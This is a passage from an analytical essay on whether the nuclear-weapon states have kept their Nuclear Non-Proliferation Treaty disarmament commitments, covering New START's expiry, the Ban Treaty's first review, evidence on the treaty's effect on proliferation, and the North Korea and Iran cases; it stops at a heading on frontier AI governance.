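Some of the largest steps toward disarmament were unilateral. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from land bases abroad and from ships. Mikhail Gorbachev responded about a week later with similar promises. Neither side's promises were part of a treaty or subject to inspections. France scrapped its land-based missiles in the 1990s, and Britain retired its last air-dropped bombs in 1998. In 2004 President George W. Bush ordered a cut of nearly half in the American stockpile, well beyond what any treaty required.

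Dismantling is the last step, and each government does it at its own pace. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia dismantles between 50 and 200 warheads a year. Dismantling is not completely final, since the United States still stores around 20,000 plutonium cores from old warheads.

Most of the decline happened in the 1990s, when the Cold War had just ended and both superpowers had far more weapons than they had a use for. Measuring from the peak also makes their record look better than measuring from 1968, when they promised to pursue an end to the arms race "at an early date". Historical estimates put the world total at a little under 40,000 that year, and it grew for another eighteen years. Today's total is less than a third of the 1968 figure, which is still a large reduction, but a good part of the 83 percent consists of weapons that the superpowers built after making the promise.

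### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The treaty could be extended only once, and the two governments did so in 2021, as To Vima's *New START Expires but Washington and Moscow Keep Talking* explains. It therefore expired on 5 February 2026.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, hoping to discourage American aid to Ukraine, but kept to the treaty's limits, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now*. However, *Responding to Putin’s Proposal to Extend New START*, from Stanford's research centre CISAC, cites an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed strategic warheads during 2024.

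In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits for one more year if the United States did the same. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang 2026) reports that President Donald Trump first called the offer a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, and on the day the treaty expired he called for a new and better one instead. The next day Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, objected that New START did not cover short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States, and did nothing about China.

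Both complaints are fair and justify negotiating a broader treaty, but they are weak reasons to refuse a one-year pause during the negotiations. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, warned the Senate that if the United States started loading more warheads onto its missiles, Russia could do so faster. Russia's foreign minister said in February that his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The limits may therefore hold for a while, but the two sides can no longer inspect each other.

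Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, notes that the two largest nuclear arsenals have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Talks have not replaced those limits. On 19 November 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on arms reductions. In the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball points out that these three governments, with Britain and France, had gone further in 2022, when they called a world without nuclear weapons their ultimate goal.

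### What became of the promises of 2000 and 2010

The parties' two most detailed attempts to put Article VI into practice are the thirteen practical steps of 2000 and the action plan of 2010. The thirteen steps named particular treaties and set a five-year target for a ban on producing material for bombs. They also called for the nuclear-weapon states to make reductions irreversible, reveal more about their arsenals, and rely less on nuclear weapons.

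The 2010 action plan had 64 actions: 22 on disarmament, 24 on non-proliferation and 18 on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Its disarmament language was mostly soft. An early draft called for the UN Secretary-General to convene a conference in 2014 to consider a road map for eliminating nuclear weapons. The nuclear-weapon states resisted, and the final text asked them only to report in 2014 on their progress.

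| Commitment | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bring the test-ban treaty into force | 2000, 2010 | Not in force; the United States and China have not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Stop nuclear test explosions in the meantime | 2000, 2010 | None of the five has openly tested since 1996; Trump has threatened to resume |
| Negotiate a ban on producing bomb material | 2000, 2010 | Negotiations never began |
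| Bring START II into force, conclude START III, preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 2000 | All three failed; the United States left the last in 2002 |
| Let the IAEA verify surplus American and Russian weapons material | 2000 | The project ended in 2002 before inspections started |
| Bring New START into force and discuss what should follow it | 2010 | In force from 2011, and both sides met its limits on time; no successor |
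| Reduce the global stockpile | 2010 | The total fell; usable warheads have risen since about 2017 |
| Reduce the role of nuclear weapons | 2000, 2010 | Reversed |
| Be more open about arsenals | 2000, 2010 | Improved around 2010, then reversed |
| Report on progress | 2000, 2010 | All five reported in 2014 |

The nuclear-weapon states mostly kept promises that suited them anyway. The United States and Russia had signed New START a month before the 2010 conference opened, and none of the five had much military need for more nuclear tests. They usually failed to keep commitments that required a government to give something up or persuade a reluctant parliament.

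The nuclear-weapon states did not cause every failure. Pakistan, which is outside the NPT, has blocked negotiations on bomb material in the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body where they were supposed to take place. The test-ban treaty also needs ratification by India, North Korea and others. But only the five could have reduced the role of nuclear weapons in their own defence policies, and they have increased it instead. Britain decided in 2025 to buy American aircraft that can carry American nuclear bombs, restoring a role its air force gave up in 1998. The Ban Monitor counts 42 states that are giving nuclear weapons a larger role in their defence, including allies that rely on another state's weapons.

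Openness about nuclear arsenals has also declined. The United States published the size of its stockpile from 2010 to 2018 and has done so only intermittently since. Britain stopped in 2021 and France in 2026. New START's official data on long-range forces is no longer available either, so the other parties now know less about whether any nuclear-weapon state is disarming than they did ten years ago.

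### Everyone is waiting for someone else

The nuclear-weapon states defend their record partly by pointing to cuts in their arsenals since the Cold War. This argument is reasonably strong for the United States and Russia, and was for France and Britain until recently. China cannot make it because its arsenal is now the largest it has ever been.

They also argue that security must improve before disarmament can go much further. In their 2022 statement, the five spoke of creating "a security environment more conducive to progress on disarmament". The historical evidence for this is good, since the deepest cuts followed the end of the Cold War. The 2000 text also supports their argument slightly, because it tied their steps towards disarmament to international stability and "undiminished security for all".

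But arms control also affects the security environment. The superpowers agreed to their first limits in 1972, while the United States was still fighting in Vietnam. New START's inspections and data made each side less afraid of the other, and the security environment worsened when they lost them. There is also no test for whether the condition has been met. A government that wants to keep its weapons can always find a threat, and the five nuclear-weapon states contribute heavily to the insecurity they cite.

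Finally, each nuclear-weapon state wants another to join or to go first. The United States wants China in the talks. Russia has long wanted British and French weapons counted as well. Britain and France say their arsenals are already small.

China's version of this argument is the most developed. The State Council Information Office's policy paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025) assigns a "special and primary" responsibility to the countries with the largest arsenals. It calls on them to make "drastic and substantial reductions" first, in a verifiable, irreversible and legally binding way, according to the translation in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Chinese White Paper on Arms Control in the New Era*. In China's view, only then would conditions exist for complete disarmament. In February 2026 China's disarmament ambassador,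 Shen Jian, said more bluntly that his country "will not take part in nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage".

China has a reasonable case on reductions, since Russia has about seven times as many usable warheads and the United States about six times as many. A treaty with equal percentage cuts would preserve that gap, and one with equal ceilings would require nothing of China for years. China has a much weaker case for staying out of talks. Article VI binds each party and does not mention the size of its arsenal, and China could discuss a cap, advance notice of missile launches or an exchange of data without giving up a warhead. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* describes the formula as a way of avoiding serious discussions. China is also expanding its own arsenal, which makes it harder to believe that it is waiting for the others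 to reduce theirs.

Kimball wants all five nuclear-weapon states to start by freezing their launchers at current numbers. A freeze is easier to negotiate and check than cuts. But it would roughly lock in the American and Russian lead in warheads, so China would probably refuse it.

### The answers of the other parties

The New Agenda Coalition formed in 1998, when Ireland, Sweden, South Africa and five other governments concluded that the nuclear-weapon states had lost interest in disarmament once the NPT became permanent. In 2000 it negotiated the thirteen steps on disarmament directly with the nuclear-weapon states and wrote much of the text. Its main reply to them is that Article VI does not make disarmament conditional on better international security, just as the treaty does not let non-nuclear-weapon states postpone inspections until their neighbours become less threatening.

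The coalition accepts gradual steps, provided that somebody measures them. In 2014 it also circulated a paper on the legal forms that "effective measures" might take, including a detailed convention to eliminate the weapons, with inspections, and a short treaty that would simply ban them.

The Non-Aligned Movement has wanted a timetable for disarmament, and at the 2010 conference it proposed eliminating nuclear weapons in three five-year phases ending in 2025. The five nuclear-weapon states never seriously considered the proposal. They objected, understandably, that nobody can schedule disarmament fifteen years ahead, but without dates the other parties cannot show that a nuclear-weapon state is late.

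### Have they kept it?

Critics of the five nuclear-weapon states have become more direct. Kimball writes that none of the five "can credibly claim they are complying" with Article VI. Kristensen and colleagues write, slightly more cautiously, that the nuclear-armed states appear to plan to keep large arsenals indefinitely, and that this conflicts with the "objective and spirit" of the treaty.

Whether the United States and Russia have met the good-faith test depends on the period. Between 1987 and 2010 they signed several agreements that substantially reduced their forces, which is hard to call bad faith. Since then they have agreed only to extend the last of these by five years. Russia rejected American proposals for follow-on talks in 2023 and later offered a freeze, which the United States did not take up, so each has some grounds for blaming the other.

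The case against China is simpler, because it openly declines to negotiate while expanding its arsenal. France and Britain are also enlarging their arsenals, and no current talks cover their forces. On the evidence of the last few years, none of the five states is doing much to pursue disarmament negotiations, though a court would struggle to establish which of them is responsible for the lack of talks.

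### Regional zones

Latin American states agreed to a nuclear-weapon-free zone by treaty in 1967. Other states without nuclear weapons then set up zones in the South Pacific (1985), Southeast Asia (1995), Africa (1996) and Central Asia (2006). More than 100 states now belong to one.

The zones go further than the NPT in two ways. Their members may not let another country station nuclear weapons on their territory, whereas the NPT does not clearly forbid this. The zone treaties also have protocols in which the five nuclear-weapon states make legally binding promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against members. The NPT's drafters left out such promises.

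The five nuclear-weapon states have been slow to promise not to use nuclear weapons against countries in nuclear-weapon-free zones. All five have ratified the protocol for Latin America that contains this promise. The United States signed the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia, but its Senate has not approved them. None of the five signed the Southeast Asian protocol for nearly thirty years, because that zone covers wide stretches of sea where their submarines might sail. These zones can keep nuclear weapons out of a region without requiring any state to reduce its arsenal.

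### From humanitarian conferences to a ban

The Ban Treaty grew out of a sentence in the 2010 final document, in which all parties expressed "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of nuclear weapons. Norway, Mexico and Austria followed it with three conferences in 2013 and 2014, where doctors, physicists and relief agencies presented evidence on what a nuclear explosion does to a city and whether anyone could help the survivors. The Red Cross concluded that no organisation could respond adequately.

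Attendance grew from 127 states in Oslo to 146 in Nayarit and 158 in Vienna. The five nuclear-weapon states jointly stayed away from Oslo, complaining that the meeting would distract from practical steps, but Britain and the United States attended in Vienna.

The organisers copied the campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, in which willing states had banned a weapon without waiting for the main military powers. Austria ended the Vienna conference with a pledge to "fill the legal gap" on nuclear weapons, and well over 100 governments endorsed it. Supporters then took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority can decide. Any one of the nuclear-weapon states could have blocked it in the Conference on Disarmament or at an NPT review.

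On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against it, and Singapore abstained. The treaty took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, help anyone else to do so, or host another country's weapons. A nuclear-armed state can join by disarming first or by agreeing to a plan to disarm with deadlines.

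In late September 2025 the Ban Treaty had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia. Egypt has not signed either, despite its complaints about the NPT.

### The first review of the Ban Treaty

The parties to the nuclear weapons ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. Governments arrived wanting progress on verifying disarmament and on aid for people harmed by nuclear weapons, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026).

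The parties to the nuclear weapons ban treaty adopted a political declaration and nine decisions, all by consensus. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund, so the mechanism's long-term financing is unsettled. Under the ban treaty, a party that has used or tested nuclear weapons is responsible for assisting the countries it harmed. No state that carried out such tests is a party, so the cost falls on affected countries such as Kazakhstan and Kiribati and on whoever volunteers to help them.

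The declaration attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts" (quoted in the Jiji Press report *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*, 2026) and called on all other states to join the Ban Treaty. Six months earlier, the NPT's parties had failed to agree on anything of substance. The Ban Treaty's consensus is less impressive than this contrast suggests, because its members could easily agree on deterrence with every state that practises it outside the treaty.

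### Does the ban divide the older treaty?

The United States, Britain and France announced in 2017 that they would never join the Ban Treaty, and in 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states said that it contradicted and risked undermining the NPT. They worried that dissatisfied governments would put less effort into the NPT once they had a second forum. They also worried about inspections, because the Ban Treaty requires members to keep whatever safeguards they already have, or to accept a comprehensive agreement if they have none, but does not require the stronger Additional Protocol. Critics also say that the Ban Treaty puts pressure only on democracies, since campaigners can lobby in Berlin or London but hardly in Moscow or Beijing.

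Supporters reply that the Ban Treaty carries out Article VI, because the states that wrote it were negotiating an effective measure towards nuclear disarmament. Starting with a prohibition has precedent, since governments banned biological and chemical weapons before they had destroyed all their stocks. The Ban Treaty's preamble also calls the NPT the cornerstone of the disarmament and non-proliferation regime. The five nuclear-weapon states refused to attend a disarmament negotiation that the General Assembly had convened, which is hard to reconcile with their promise to pursue such negotiations.

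So far, events support the Ban Treaty's defenders on whether it divides NPT parties. The last two NPT reviews failed mainly over Ukraine and Iran. No party has left the NPT in favour of the ban, and Ireland, Mexico and South Africa remain among the most active participants in both treaties. The complaint about inspections is also weak, because the NPT does not require the Additional Protocol either. The objection about democracies is stronger, though it applies to almost any public campaign on security.

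It is harder to argue that the ban has been effective. Speaking for her organisation at the December conference, Libby Flatoff credited it with strengthening norms against nuclear use, testing and threats, but she also said that it "has not put adequate pressure" on the nuclear-weapon states (Arms Control Association, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit*, 2026). The number of usable warheads has risen every year since the ban took effect. The ban may still work slowly, by making nuclear weapons less respectable or by discouraging banks from investing in their makers, but no such effect is visible yet in the number of warheads.

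### Leaving in protest

In *Ditch the NPT* (2021), the political scientists Joelien Pretorius and Tom Sauer proposed that non-nuclear-weapon states withdraw from the NPT and rely on the Ban Treaty. They argue that the NPT gives undeserved legitimacy to five states' arsenals, and that the five have not disarmed despite fifty years of patience from the others. States that left would still renounce nuclear weapons, but under a treaty with the same rules for everybody.

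The proposal addresses the other parties' lack of leverage. Since 1995 they have had no renewal vote to bargain with, and a credible threat by fifty or sixty of them to leave the treaty might alarm the nuclear-weapon states more than further criticism would. Governments have occasionally tried smaller protests. Egypt, for example, walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013 because a promised conference on a Middle East zone had not taken place. Egypt later returned, but the conference still did not take place on the terms it wanted.

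Withdrawing from the NPT in protest would probably hurt the states that left more than it hurt the five nuclear-weapon states. Those that left would lose their treaty right to demand disarmament, because Article VI does not bind the nuclear-weapon states towards outsiders. A standard safeguards agreement lasts only while a state belongs to the NPT, so each would have to arrange new inspections or leave a gap. A government that wanted nuclear weapons could also leave at the same time and call its departure a protest. Iran is now discussing withdrawal, and if it left with the others, its neighbours would find it hard to tell whether it was protesting or seeking a bomb.

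Pretorius and Sauer could answer that the Ban Treaty's own inspection duty would close most of the gap if every departing state had joined it first. That is true in principle, but fewer than half of the NPT's parties belong to the Ban Treaty, and the non-members include most of the industrialised countries that could build a bomb quickly. No state has taken up the proposal. South Africa, which presided over the Ban Treaty's review in December, was still asking the five nuclear-weapon states at the NPT conference that spring to keep their promises of 2000 and 2010.

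## Did the treaty limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite the dispute over disarmament?

The nuclear-weapon states have lately done little to disarm, yet very few other states have built the bomb. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but there are only nine today. Scheinman (2021), a former US envoy on non-proliferation, points out that the number had not changed in thirty years, because South Africa gave up its weapons and North Korea built some. The treaty probably deserves part of the credit, though nobody has been able to measure how much. Slow disarmament seems to have done more to weaken support for strict inspections than to push states into building weapons.

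### What the count proves

Kennedy's figure is a poor baseline because he was warning about what would happen if diplomacy failed. Carl Robichaud, in Asterisk, traces the warning to a secret study that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had given Kennedy a month earlier. The study listed eight states that might have nuclear weapons by 1973 and predicted that many more would follow as costs fell.

| State on McNamara's list | Weapons | The treaty |
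|---|---|---|
| China | Tested in 1964 | Joined in 1992 as a nuclear-weapon state |
| Israel | Built in secret by 1967 | Never joined |
| India | First explosion in 1974 | Never joined |
| South Africa | Built six, then dismantled them | Joined in 1991 |
| Sweden | None | Joined in 1970 |
| Australia | None | Joined in 1973 |
| West Germany | None | Joined in 1975 |
| Japan | None | Joined in 1976 |

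Half the states on the list built nuclear weapons, so the forecast had some basis. The four that joined the treaty in the 1970s never built any, while India, Israel and South Africa built theirs outside it. This pattern is weaker evidence that the treaty works than it seems, because it would also appear if governments that wanted the bomb refused to sign.

The pace of proliferation is somewhat better evidence. Six states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1967, and only four have done so since, although many more now have the necessary industry. But the early builders included the world's strongest military powers, which had the most money and the most reason to build them. The pace might have slowed even without the treaty once those states had nuclear weapons.

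*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a selection problem that makes the treaty's effect hard to measure. Some governments never wanted nuclear weapons and lost nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined under pressure, then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too risky. In a few countries, a new leader may have regretted a predecessor's signature but feared that leaving would reveal a plan to build weapons. The treaty restrained only the governments that would otherwise have sought weapons, and researchers cannot reliably tell which ones those were, because a government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to behave like one that doesn't.

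Researchers could solve this problem only if countries had joined the treaty by lottery. They also have few cases and often have to guess when secret programmes started and ended, so reclassifying one or two countries can change a result. According to CSIS, six of thirteen earlier statistical studies found less proliferation among the treaty's members. The other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

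### Comparing similar states inside and outside

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to deal with selection, in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, and matched country-years (one country in one year) inside the treaty with very similar ones outside it. They compared how often the two groups sought or acquired nuclear weapons.

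CSIS reports that the estimated chance that a state was pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. Fuhrmann and Lupu also tested whether a factor they had not measured could reverse their finding, and found that its effect would have to be quite large.

This is good evidence that the treaty made a difference. It is weaker evidence for the exact size of the effect, because researchers can match countries only on what they can observe, and they cannot observe a leader's private intentions. If two countries look alike in the data but only one is secretly planning a bomb, that country is probably also the one that stays out of the treaty.

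Comparing members with non-members can also miss the treaty's effects on non-members. If the wider system of inspections and export controls had made Argentina less afraid of a Brazilian bomb, Argentina might have restrained itself before joining, and the comparison would understate the treaty's effect. But if the United States would have pressed its allies not to build weapons even without a treaty, the comparison would overstate the treaty's effect by including the results of American pressure. Since nearly every state had joined by the late 1990s, the comparison also provides little evidence about the last thirty years.

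### The treaty as superpower collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman built a game-theoretic model in which the treaty has to be both a voluntary bargain and a superpower cartel. They argue that the superpowers had to coerce some states, but that this was practical only if most others complied voluntarily.

Suppose thirty states could build a nuclear weapon. Twenty-five would prefer that no new state had one, while five want one regardless. The twenty-five have no reason to arm if the superpowers reliably stop the five. Otherwise, some of the twenty-five will arm to protect themselves, their neighbours will follow, and there will soon be too many states to coerce.

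Each superpower also needed the other's help. If the United States had restrained West Germany while the Soviet Union let its own allies acquire nuclear weapons, the Americans would have taken on the burden of enforcement and ended up worse off. Coe and Vaynman think both governments decided to cooperate after seeing how disruptive newly nuclear-armed allies could be, as France was within NATO and China was towards Moscow.

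They tested the theory against the history of the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and against a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They found the pattern of enforcement that the model predicts. This supports their account of how the system operated, but the data cannot show how many states would have built weapons if the superpowers had done nothing. Their conclusion that the regime "substantially reduced proliferation" depends on the model being right about what those states would have done.

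*Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017) collected responses from historians and political scientists. Leopoldo Nuti, who studies Italy's nuclear history, doubted that France and China had caused the superpowers to cooperate. In his view, Moscow's main concern was always Germany, and the superpowers began to cooperate because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe. If Nuti is right, the superpowers did collude, but for a different reason, which affects whether anyone could repeat it.

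Julia Macdonald found the argument convincing but asked whether it still applied after the Cold War. In the model, two superpowers share the burden. She wondered whether the United States would continue to bear it alone, and whether China would want to cooperate as the Soviet Union had.

Enforcement was also uneven during the Cold War. In another contribution to Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Hal Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying of Pakistan's nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Pakistan was useful to the United States against the Soviet Union, and it later acquired nuclear weapons.

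### Alliances, sanctions and export controls

Other researchers give more credit to policies outside the treaty. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a collection of studies on nuclear policy, report that Bleek and Lorber (2014) found that promises of nuclear protection reduce allies' incentives to build their own weapons. Selection is probably less of a problem here, because the United States tended to protect countries in danger, such as West Germany and South Korea, which one would expect to want a bomb most. It is harder to tell how much of the reassurance came from the promise and how much from the American troops stationed there, a question Brands raises.

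Sanctions are hard to judge by the cases in which governments imposed them, because in most of them the threat of sanctions had already failed. Robichaud writes in Asterisk that sanctions have a mixed record in hard cases, but that the prospect of them has deterred other states. If so, the successes are weapons programmes that never began, which leave little evidence.

Export controls probably delayed countries seeking nuclear weapons rather than stopping any of them permanently. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the main suppliers agreed on common guidelines for sensitive exports, which made bomb programmes slower and more expensive. The network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold enrichment technology abroad, still evaded the controls. Case histories can show this kind of delay, but not how many governments gave up because of it.

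Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023) argue in *The End of Inhibition?* that American persuasion, coercion and institution-building have helped keep proliferation slow since 1945, more than twenty years before the treaty, but that American policy is becoming less effective. A decline in American influence would test how much the treaty can do without it.

Some of these explanations are complementary. Suppliers' export rules put Article III(2) into practice, and American protection helped persuade Italy and West Germany to ratify the treaty. The treaty in turn gave Washington a promise it could ask allies to make and inspectors who could check compliance. The treaty itself probably made the other tools easier to use, by revealing suspicious programmes earlier and giving other governments a legal reason to object.

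### Does slow disarmament weaken non-proliferation?

Many diplomats believe that other states will do less to stop the spread of nuclear weapons if the nuclear-weapon states do not disarm. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, Knopf (2012) sorted the arguments about this link by whether they rely on security, institutions, norms, domestic politics or psychology. Security and psychological arguments, for example, need quite different evidence. A security argument would be that a country feels less need for a bomb when the powers threatening it have fewer nuclear weapons. A psychological one would be that officials who feel cheated stop cooperating, even where cooperation still serves their country.

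According to a policy brief on Knopf's article from Harvard's Belfer Center, most critics see no link between disarmament and proliferation because other things drive proliferation. They note that the United States and Russia made large cuts without any noticeable increase in support for non-proliferation. Some critics expect disarmament to encourage proliferation, since American disarmament might worry allies who rely on American weapons and lead them to build their own.

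The 1990s weaken the critics' historical point. The deepest cuts to nuclear arsenals came in that decade, when France and China also joined the treaty, its parties made it permanent and the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. But the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme could explain most of this, so the decade doesn't settle the argument for either side.

Knopf concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation but will not solve its problems on their own. Knopf based this conclusion on a judgement about which arguments are stronger and did not measure the effect.

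The case that slow disarmament led states to build nuclear weapons is weak. Pakistan was responding to India, Israel feared its Arab neighbours, and North Korea feared the United States and South Korea. None of them seems likely to have stopped if the superpowers had cut their arsenals faster. India is the best counterexample, given its objections in the 1960s, but it was also worried about China.

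Broken promises could still matter if, as Kaplow (2014) argues, a state gives something up in exchange for similar restraint by others, and so uses a treaty's track record to judge whether the exchange will last. But a state worried about its neighbours probably cares most about whether they have stayed unarmed, and the treaty has done far better on that than on Article VI.

It is more plausible that anger over disarmament made states less willing to accept inspections. Brazil's 2008 national defence strategy ruled out accepting further treaty restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament, and the Non-Aligned Movement still makes a similar argument about new safeguards. But Brazil also wanted to protect its enrichment technology and the nuclear-powered submarine it was developing. Anger over disarmament was probably not decisive for most states, since the number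 with an Additional Protocol in force rose from roughly 100 at the end of 2010 to 144 in mid-2025, while disarmament stalled. It may still explain some of the remaining refusals.

The events of 2010 give a rough test of whether disarmament wins support for sanctions from states without nuclear weapons. In April the United States and Russia signed New START, and in May the review conference agreed on an action plan. If disarmament had this effect, it should have appeared then. In June the Security Council voted on new sanctions against Iran. Brazil and Turkey voted against them because they had just negotiated their own nuclear fuel deal with Tehran and did not want it to fail. Russia and China voted in favour.

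Cooperation among the major powers therefore mattered more to that vote than gratitude for arms cuts. That cooperation has since broken down. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, reported in January 2026 that Russia and China were obstructing sanctions they had once supported. It also warned that an arms race among the three largest powers would encourage other states to arm. Rivalry among the major powers makes both disarmament and enforcement harder, so both can decline at the same time even if neither causes the other to.

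### How North Korea left

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its inspection agreement into force until 1992. Inspectors soon found evidence that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the IAEA demanded access to two more sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993. It suspended the notice in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme.

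That agreement collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of enriching uranium in secret. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty almost immediately. It argued that it had served all but one day of its three months' notice ten years earlier.

Many governments rejected this calculation because Article X has no provision for pausing and restarting a notice. But a new notice would have expired in April 2003, so this objection delays the withdrawal by only three months. A broader objection is that a state already in breach should not be able to escape the consequences by leaving. The treaty contains no such rule, and nobody with the authority to settle the question has done so. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal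 announcement, which left the country's legal status unclear.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* states that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea's case weakens this claim somewhat. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies thought the country might already have enough plutonium for one or two bombs. Inspectors had detected the problem early, but this did not help much because other governments could not agree on a response they were willing to carry out.

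### Iran, inside the treaty and under attack

Iran's government presents itself as a loyal member of the treaty that the United States and Israel attacked anyway. In October 2026 its foreign ministry spokesman said that Iran had fully kept its obligations since 1970 but had still suffered military attacks and the assassination of its scientists, Sputnik reported. *Iran’s NPT exit debate* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, describes a crisis of confidence in safeguards and reports that members of the Assembly of Experts, which chooses the supreme leader, have called for Iran to reconsider its membership.

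Iran has not fully complied with its safeguards agreement. The IAEA's Board found in 2005 that Iran had broken it by hiding nuclear activities for years, and made a similar finding on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran. Iran does have a strong complaint about a separate agreement, the 2015 deal that limited its enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States abandoned that deal in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying with it. Iran later enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, and stopped applying the Additional Protocol.

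Iran was therefore not a state in good standing when it was attacked, but the attackers struck sites that the IAEA had been inspecting. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the twelve-day campaign in June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but inspectors had never visited. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the attackers hit nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but Xinhua reports that the memorandum's sixty-day deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August.

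The NPT does not forbid attacks on nuclear sites or oblige its members to defend one another against them. An earlier precedent was Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor, which was under safeguards at a time when Iraq was a member. The Security Council condemned the attack but did not punish Israel.

The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that granting access was "Iran's legal obligation". He is right about the law, because Article III has no exception for war. Iran replied in November that it could not discuss monitoring while it faced military threats, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). This objection has some practical merit, because an inspector's report might show an attacker which equipment had survived. The IAEA suggested "incremental steps" instead, according to Hürriyet Daily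 News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

The Board's meeting on 19 November changed little. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that the four countries were blaming the victim for the aggressor's actions (*Press TV's Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

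### Why Iran has not left

Iran is still a party to the treaty in December 2026. On 23 November it had not yet decided whether to withdraw, and because withdrawal requires three months' notice, it could not lawfully leave before late February 2027. The Russian magazine Profile (2026) reported that same day that withdrawal bills were registered in Iran's parliament and that a senior member, Ebrahim Azizi, saw the will to pass them.

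In September the lawmaker who proposed an urgent bill argued that membership brought Iran only harm. The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) also quoted Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's national security committee, who said that higher officials had ruled out withdrawal. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, and warned that even debating withdrawal could do Iran further harm. If a state gives notice before it has a weapon, its enemies know they have limited time to attack.

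Iran would also lose diplomatic support by leaving. The Russian newspaper Izvestia (2026) reported that neither Russia nor China backed withdrawal. For now Iran gains more by threatening to leave than by leaving. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reports that Iran's security council secretary, Mohsen Rezaei, tied a possible exit to renewed attacks. Iran keeps the legal protections and diplomatic standing of a member while denying inspectors the access that membership requires, and a state in that position has less reason to leave than to stay without complying.

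Comparing Iran with North Korea is an unreliable way to judge whether the bomb protects a country better than the treaty does, though some governments will conclude from it that the bomb does. North Korea could devastate Seoul with artillery before it had a nuclear weapon, and it borders China. Iran had neither advantage, and it enriched uranium far beyond any ordinary civilian need. Japan and Brazil also enrich uranium, under full inspection, and neither has been bombed for it. Such states are probably protected by other governments' belief that their programmes are peaceful, which inspections help to create as long as inspectors have access.

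## What do proposals for governing frontier AI take from the treaty?

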